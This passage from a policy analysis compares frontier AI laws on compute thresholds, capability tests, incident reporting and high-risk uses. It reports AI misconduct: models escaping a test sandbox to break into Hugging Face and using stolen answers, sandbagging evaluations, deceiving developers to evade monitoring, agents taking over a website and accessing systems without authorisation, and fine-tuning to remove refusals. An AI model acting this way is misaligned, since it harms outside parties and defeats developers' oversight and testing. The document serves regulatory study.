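If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens of its own. The Commission concedes that few modifications are that large today and says it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

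Suppose an outside firm did the last stage of the example, adding 10^25 operations to a model that had already taken 9.5 × 10^25. Its addition is about 11 per cent of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. But if the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it has to use a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of the legal threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm's modification is three times that, so it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. The firm could therefore have no provider duties or the heaviest ones for the same work, depending on what the supplier disclosed.

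For models without systemic risk, the consequences are mild because the new provider documents only its own changes and data. The rule's weakness is that, as Casper and colleagues point out, modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for example, would take far less than a third of its original compute.

### The case for compute

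Supporters of compute thresholds usually argue that developers know the figure before release, that it is cheap to check, and that it tracks capability.

Developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they start training it, because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission relies on this when it asks providers to estimate their compute before pretraining begins. California's legislature likewise requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them.

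Compute used after pretraining is harder to predict. Legislators wrote the first compute thresholds when pretraining took about 99 per cent of training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share used in later training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. A developer can decide on another round of reinforcement learning months after its first estimate. The EU therefore requires providers to track a model's total training compute throughout its life. This works as long as training happens in distinct rounds, but a model that learned continuously from its users would never have a final total.

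Checking the number is cheap for the developer. The Commission gives a formula that needs only four records,

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is now the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieve. With 25,000 chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent for 8 million seconds (about 93 days), C is 8 × 10^25, the pretraining run in the example.

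Outsiders without those records have to estimate compute. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI does this using a language model's benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 in mid-2025, but by May 2026 CSIS was using Epoch's data to count the same model above 10^26. A regulator that can demand the developer's logs can therefore check compute easily, but the public can't check it for models near a threshold, where an error can change how a model is classified.

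Whether compute tracks capability is the most contested part of the argument. The two are correlated, since Epoch's method would not work otherwise. But Epoch took two precautions that correspond to two of the main objections. It calibrated the method on models of similar efficiency and did not apply it to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to compute differently.

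Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If, for example, training became three times as efficient every year, 10^25 operations in 2026 would achieve what 2.7 × 10^26 achieved in 2023. A model far below the old threshold could then be as dangerous as the models it was meant to catch, and many models above it would be well behind the frontier.

The model's design also matters. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those use compute. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations if each token passes through every parameter, but 4.5 × 10^24 if it passes through only 50 billion. The EU presumes systemic risk in the first case but not in the second. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, list several such designs in *Beyond FLOPs* and expect more.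 They also note that compute can overstate capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes the same point, reporting that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, with results not markedly better than those of smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability, because a small student model inherits ability developed with another model's compute. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan report matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models were probably below 10^25 operations, so neither the EU's threshold nor California's would have covered them.

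The count leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer and about 10^16 if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. The extra reasoning often makes the answer much better but doesn't change the training total. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model. The compute used to run models is now substantial. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

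Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers might stop training just short of a threshold and sell models that are more error-prone than they need to be. In California, this seems unlikely for a small developer, which would have to make its product much worse to avoid a short report. It is more plausible in Illinois, where a large developer that stays under the threshold also avoids an annual audit.

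Compute remains a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, because those who push general capability furthest still tend to use a great deal of it, and they know before they start that they will. But it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is, and it misses small models that are unusually capable. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want some bright line, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unable to tell whether the law covers them.

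### How many models the thresholds catch

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but could not rule out. That uncertainty helps explain why the CSIS report, which used Epoch's estimates a year later, counted only about 18. Epoch also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so a regulator that treated each version as a new model would have a longer list.

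The median scenario in Epoch's forecast, published on 30 May 2025, had 10 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, had 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive scenario had 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. A model counts as notable if, for instance, it is highly cited, widely used or the best of its time, so the forecast leaves out many ordinary models, especially small ones.

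CSIS's count of three models above 10^26 in May 2026 is well below Epoch's median projection. Either the number of very large training runs has grown more slowly than Epoch expected, or developers have become better at concealing them. The second explanation would make it harder to enforce a threshold using public information.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from April 2025, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Its main source is Epoch's data on notable models, so it does not independently support Epoch's forecast. Sexton cites projections of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26 by 2030. If those are right, two-thirds of the models above the EU threshold will by then also exceed the American one, and the tenfold gap between the thresholds will matter less than it does now. The number of models between the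 two thresholds could still be higher than these figures suggest, because models well behind the frontier are less likely to count as notable.

A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the list of covered models short. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run. But a developer could no longer know in advance whether the law covered it, since that would depend on what its rivals were training. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing a fixed threshold once a year.

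### Testing what the model can do

A capability test measures what legislators care about. It can catch a small distilled model and account for answering time if testers give the model plenty of it. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Sexton makes a similar proposal.

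The EU already uses a capability test as an exception to its compute threshold. A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk must submit evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission judges this evidence but does not produce its own. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe.

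If regulators tested every model themselves, they would still have to draw a line through noisy scores. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and gives each score a range of uncertainty:

| Model | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

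A law with a cut-off of 160 would cover two of these models by their scores, but 160 lies within the range of all three, so two careful laboratories could easily disagree about whether the law covers GPT-5.4 Pro. The results also depend on the prompts, the tools the model can use and how long it may think. To get comparable results, regulators therefore need to agree on the whole procedure as well as the benchmark. There has been some progress. Sexton cites a February 2026 publication in which an international network of government testing bodies set out areas of consensus on how to run automated evaluations.

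Developers can also distort test results. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, argues that any technical condition for applying a rule tends to be either vague, such as the verdict of an expert panel, or so specific that developers can manipulate it. They can train a model towards the test or make it underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer whose duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. They also point out that some dangers arise during training, before anyone can say what the model will be able to do. A law triggered by test results would apply too late to address those dangers.

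Whether the standard is relative or absolute also matters. Under a relative standard like the EU's, a model can leave the category simply because others overtake it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) matched the cyber capabilities of the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. That model is behind the frontier by a relative standard, but in absolute terms it is as capable as models that were at the frontier in the spring, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A relative standard suits a law about new and poorly understood abilities, while an absolute one suits a law about a specific danger such as cyberattacks.

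### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the institution. A drug, by contrast, stays much the same after approval, so regulators can approve each product separately.

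Some of the dangers they have in mind do not come from any one model. A spy may steal an unpublished training method, or an employee may sabotage the system that monitors the other systems. Supervising the company also avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer would regularly report its findings across all its models, and would report major decisions in between, whatever it called them. That would remove most of the need for something like the one-third rule, at least within a single company.

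The obvious objection is that a company could evade the test by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators have long dealt with this by looking at who controls whom, and that the handful of companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. They argue that the largest developers will still need special supervision if dangerous models spread widely, but admit they have no very good answer for small companies that have such models.

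Their claim that a company test needs less updating is only half convincing, because the list of leading companies changes slowly but the amounts they spend change quickly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, nearly as fast as the largest training runs, which Epoch's forecast assumes grow 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 would have fallen below a $1 billion threshold, but that threshold is now far below what a leading developer spends.

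Dollar thresholds do not measure risk any more directly than compute does. An analysis for the California Assembly lists raising SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Those changes also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

SB 53 as enacted is a hybrid. A developer comes under the law by training one large model, but many of the duties then concern how the company is run. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the compute test's counting problems.

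### Naming models one by one

Designation lets a regulator correct the mistakes of any general test. For instance, the regulator can name a distilled model that performs as well as the leading models, without lowering the threshold for everyone. It can also weigh evidence that no formula would include, such as how many businesses depend on the model.

Designation by a regulator leaves developers uncertain, because a firm can calculate its compute but cannot predict how the regulator will judge its model. In the EU, the duties for a designated model begin when the Commission informs the provider, which may have been selling the model for months by then. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it and did not. The duties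 then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

Designation also depends on the regulator knowing enough to choose well. The regulator needs staff who can test models and a way to find out about the ones that matter, and it will always be tempted to name the famous models first. Designation would work badly as the only test, but it works better as a supplement to a threshold that already catches most of the relevant models, because the regulator then has to deal only with exceptions.

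### Where two regulators would agree

Annual revenue is the easiest test for regulators to share. Two regulators who use the same audited accounts, count the same affiliates and apply the same exchange rate will agree on whether a company exceeds the threshold. Spending on AI is harder to measure, because regulators would first have to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a data centre's cost belongs to AI development. Regulators can use either measure to identify companies that can afford heavy duties, but not to identify dangerous models.

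Compute can come close to the same reliability if regulators adopt one list of what counts. With a 30 per cent margin of error and a threshold of 10^26, they should agree about any model with a reported total below about 7.7 × 10^25 or above about 1.43 × 10^26. Between those figures, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The example model, at 1.05 × 10^26, falls in this range, so regulators would need a tie-breaking rule to classify it. They could take the developer's best estimate as final, or cover every model whose upper estimate exceeds the threshold. Either rule would work if both regulators used it and saw the same itemised report.

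Two regulators who each ran their own capability tests would probably agree about the strongest and weakest models but disagree about many in between. They could avoid this by accepting a single laboratory's result, or by agreeing on the procedure in advance, including what happens when a model's range of scores overlaps the cut-off. Designation is even harder to duplicate, because two panels can weigh the same evidence differently without either making a mistake. The small distilled model would be classified the same way in both places only if one regulator adopted the other's decision or both decided together.

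## Which harms and incidents the frontier laws cover

Two regulators whose rules apply to the same model can still require its developer to guard against different dangers and report different incidents. Developers must assess and plan for possible harms that the EU calls *systemic risk* and California, New York and Illinois call *catastrophic risk*. They must also report events that have already happened, which the EU calls *serious incidents* and the three states call *critical safety incidents*.

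Schwab and colleagues note that neither American term has a direct counterpart in the EU, although each resembles an EU term. For example, a single death can be reportable in the EU but not in California, while the reverse can be true when a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a frontier model materially contributes, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

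- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The harm must come from a single incident, so two incidents that each kill 30 people do not add up to a catastrophe under these laws. According to Gluck, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes information that was already public in a similar form, as well as lawful activity by the federal government.

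The condition about human oversight may exclude attacks that people direct, even very destructive ones. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, the damage meets the threshold, but the model arguably did none of the three things on the list.

New York originally set a higher casualty threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage, before the state adopted California's wording.

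### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms from the developer to the final user. The definition sets no casualty or damage thresholds.

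Commentators disagree about how many risks the EU's rules cover. CSIS describes the EU's approach as broad, covering infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists only four high-risk domains. Both descriptions have a basis in the rules, and the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, explains the difference.

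A provider that follows the Code must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

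The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It lists candidates across the five areas of harm in the Act's definition, studies them and decides which are systemic for its model. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, environmental harm and concentration of power. The provider must consider such risks, but it must fully assess only those it identifies as systemic.

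CSIS is therefore right about how far the EU's rules can reach, and Gomez and colleagues are right about the minimum that applies to every provider. Part of the disagreement also comes from confusing two of the Act's terms. Infrastructure disruption and environmental harm appear in its definition of a serious incident, not in its definition of systemic risk.

Three of the four mandatory risks have close American equivalents, but manipulation does not. The EU's cyber category is wider than its American equivalent because it covers models that help human attackers, such as the criminal gang in the example above.

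### What makes an incident reportable

In the EU Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), these are a single death or serious harm to a person's health; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised.

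A critical safety incident under the state laws is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

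The deception clause does not apply to behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Gomez and colleagues quote a wider version of the clause on model weights that includes property damage. That version comes from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, while the reporting provisions require death or bodily injury.

Published comparisons can mix up the EU AI Act's two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as a hiring tool, and Article 55 covers models with systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields compared SB 53 with the Article 73 duty and found similar 15-day limits. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) states that it does not deal with the duty on models. For a frontier developer, the relevant provisions are Article 55 and the Code.

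### Who must be told, and how fast

Article 55 requires a provider to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay", which the Code turns into four specific deadlines. The first three also appear in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

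| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
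| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the Department of Financial Services in New York. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A company that wanted one procedure for all these rules would need a first report ready within two days, or within one day if there were such a risk.

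The deadlines also start at different times. The Code's periods begin when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and California's begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever is earlier.

The contents of the reports differ more than the deadlines do. A report in California includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A report under the Code includes the chain of events, the harm, the cause and the provider's response. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

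Some hypothetical events show how far apart the definitions are. Assume that every law is in force and covers the model.

| Event | EU | The three states |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Reportable under the Code within 5 days; less clear under the Act alone | Not reportable |
| A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the user dies | Reportable within 10 days | Not reportable, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
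| An attacker uses the model to wreck a regional power grid, with $200 million in damage and no injuries | Reportable within 2 days | Not reportable |
| The developer loses control of the model, and one person is seriously injured | Reportable within 15 days | Reportable |
| The model deceives its developer during ordinary work to avoid monitoring, with no harm | Probably not reportable | Reportable, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

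### What the definitions miss

Apart from deception, the American categories all require harm, and so do nearly all the European ones. Gomez and colleagues studied what such rules overlook. They drew on fields such as public health, aviation and finance to write eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert and three needed no response. They then used this exercise to look for weaknesses in SB 53 and the EU Act.

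One weakness is that a developer may detect a danger without ever learning of the harm that follows. For instance, it may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights but not what the thief does with them. If the thief later injures someone, the victim is unlikely to know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. They would require immediate reports of dangerous AI events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. They found only one such trigger in the two laws, California's deception clause. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights is arguably another, but the Act's definition does not mention such thefts.

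Neither law requires developers to report a near miss, an event that almost caused harm, and Gomez and colleagues found no other binding AI framework that does. Aviation rules, by contrast, require no-blame investigations of near misses. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that under the Code, near misses inform a provider's search for systemic risks and can oblige it to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The AI Office receives those model reports, so it may eventually learn of a near miss, but providers have no separate duty to report one.

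There would be many incidents to report. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's account of 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

The laws also treat incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might fall below a threshold for severe harm even though millions of them together would meet it. The EU's rules for digital failures at banks require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act does the same for AI.

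Some harms do not occur as separate incidents. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A duty to report "an incident" fits this badly, because the problem has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues suggest adapting the way banks monitor fraud. Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would similarly report an abnormal rise in the rate of harm, but they would first have to agree on what to count, since each company currently uses its own categories.

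Gomez and colleagues also criticise the American thresholds for leaving a gap below 50 casualties and $1 billion, which would include a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. They are right about that case, but the thresholds apply only to harm from a catastrophic risk. Loss of control or tampering with the model's weights is covered if it causes even one bodily injury.

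The exercise is modest evidence because the same people wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. But the gaps they describe do not depend on those judgements, since most are visible in the legal texts. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across their twenty jurisdictions.

Wider reporting could give regulators more reports than they can read, and developers could test less thoroughly if they had to report every unexpected result. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) proposes a broader duty where reporting is less burdensome. A short notice could cover a wide range of events, including model theft and loss of control without injury, while more demanding disclosures would stay limited to severe cases. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

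### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

**California.** Nobody was physically hurt and the known financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine its three conditions. The models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which may amount to deceiving OpenAI, but it is unclear from public accounts whether they tried to hide this. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to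 meet is that the event must demonstrate materially increased *catastrophic* risk. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with no injuries far from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and conclude that the event was arguably not reportable.

That last point is open to dispute. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks among the causes, and this incident showed that the models could carry one out without instructions. One could reply that OpenAI was testing the models because it already suspected they had this ability, so the incident revealed the risk more than it increased it. It is also unclear whether the clause applies at all, because it covers only frontier models and outsiders cannot easily tell whether either model involved exceeded 10^26 operations.

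The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so OpenAI had no obligations under them. Both use California's definition, so the same doubts would arise if a similar event happened after that date.

The EU AI Act does not exclude the event just because it happened during a test. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. An incident that involved only an unreleased model would be harder to classify, because the Act excludes models still in research or development. In this case, one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product.

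The harder question is whether the break-in led to any of the listed harms. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say it arguably did not, since there was no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They cite Herbosch (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, written with Hannes Bastians, but that article considers this event reportable, although it says future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta add that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding.

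The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. Its five-day deadline covers a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including cyberattacks, and the break-in fits that description well.

The dates in this table are based on the assumption that OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July. If it knew earlier, the deadlines were earlier too.

| Law | Was it reportable? | To whom | By when |
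|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Arguably not | Office of Emergency Services | 5 August, if reportable |
| New York RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | Department of Financial Services | 24 July, if the law had applied |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, not yet in force | The state | 24 July, if the law had applied |
| EU AI Act alone | Disputed | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | AI Office | 26 July |

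### What OpenAI and the Commission did

OpenAI did more than the narrow readings of these laws would require. It told the AI Office about the event, published a technical report and, according to Fischer and Presta, allowed an outside investigation. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also reported the event to California, whose emergency office publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

OpenAI has treated events differently. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report about thousands of OpenAI agents that allegedly took control of a German website in May. Hennis doubts that this event met the Act's definition either, and notes that the Commission did not reveal when it received the report or which article the report came under. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas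 signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had been in contact with the AI Office about another event, the RubyGems incident, but had filed no formal report. Because the definition is so vague, the company makes the first decision about what counts as serious.

The Commission had little power to respond to the Hugging Face event when it happened. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August, days after OpenAI's announcement (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

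By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

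Some reports, including *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), describe this as an investigation. Virkkunen's quoted remarks confirm the requests for information, which are not a finding that either company broke the law.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up with both companies in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission can ask all this without settling the meaning of "serious incident", because it can also request information about a provider's other duties, including its duties to assess risks and keep its models secure.

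## What counts as a high-risk use

The incident rules for frontier models cover events such as stolen weights and loss of control, so they would do little for a job applicant whom a ranking program has wrongly rejected. The program may also run on a model far below every compute threshold. A law meant to protect the applicant has to regulate what people use AI for.

A law that regulates high-risk uses classifies a system by its purpose. Under the EU AI Act, this is the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An official classifying a hiring tool under the Act could start with the sales materials, whereas an official classifying a model under California's frontier law needs the training records.

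The fullest account of the EU method is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out for comment in May and are not binding. If a provider presents a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. For example, a provider whose advertisements show its chatbot sorting job applicants can't avoid this by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms of service.

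### The EU method, step by step

The AI Act starts with products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The EU narrowed this part in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that stops lift doors from closing on someone would fit that definition, but software that predicts where the lift should wait would not, because it only saves time.

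Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex names particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because it works in one of them. Under essential services, for example, the annex covers credit scores for people but not for companies. The European Commission adds that a company loan falls outside the annex even when the lender also checks the owner's credit. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can amend it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

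Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that is on the Annex III list but does not materially influence a decision. The system has to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
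- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or linking files.

Providers cannot qualify for the exception just by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, which the Commission would assess together. Any system that profiles people is also ineligible. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance, reliability or behaviour, so this excludes most tools that score individuals.

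A small difference in what a tool does can change whether it is high-risk. The Commission treats a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications as exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk because it affects who can get the job.

Each provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

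None of these high-risk rules applies yet. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, the Annex III rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 and the rules for products on 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late.

### Korea, Colorado and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, already in force, regulates "high-impact AI". *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, describes a two-step test. A company first checks whether its system is used in a listed area. According to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, these areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear safety, biometrics, transport, and judgments that significantly affect people's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. The company then assesses whether the system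 is likely to have a significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The second step leaves a lot to judgment. Under the science ministry's 2025 guidelines, the assessment depends on which right is at stake and how far the system increases the risk to it, as well as on the system's benefits and social acceptability. A company that is unsure may ask the ministry to confirm the answer. The government can also add areas by decree, according to CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

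Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law in April and that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. Developers and deployers had a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The replacement drops that duty. It also drops the impact assessment requirement, a change that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes to mounting concern about overregulation.

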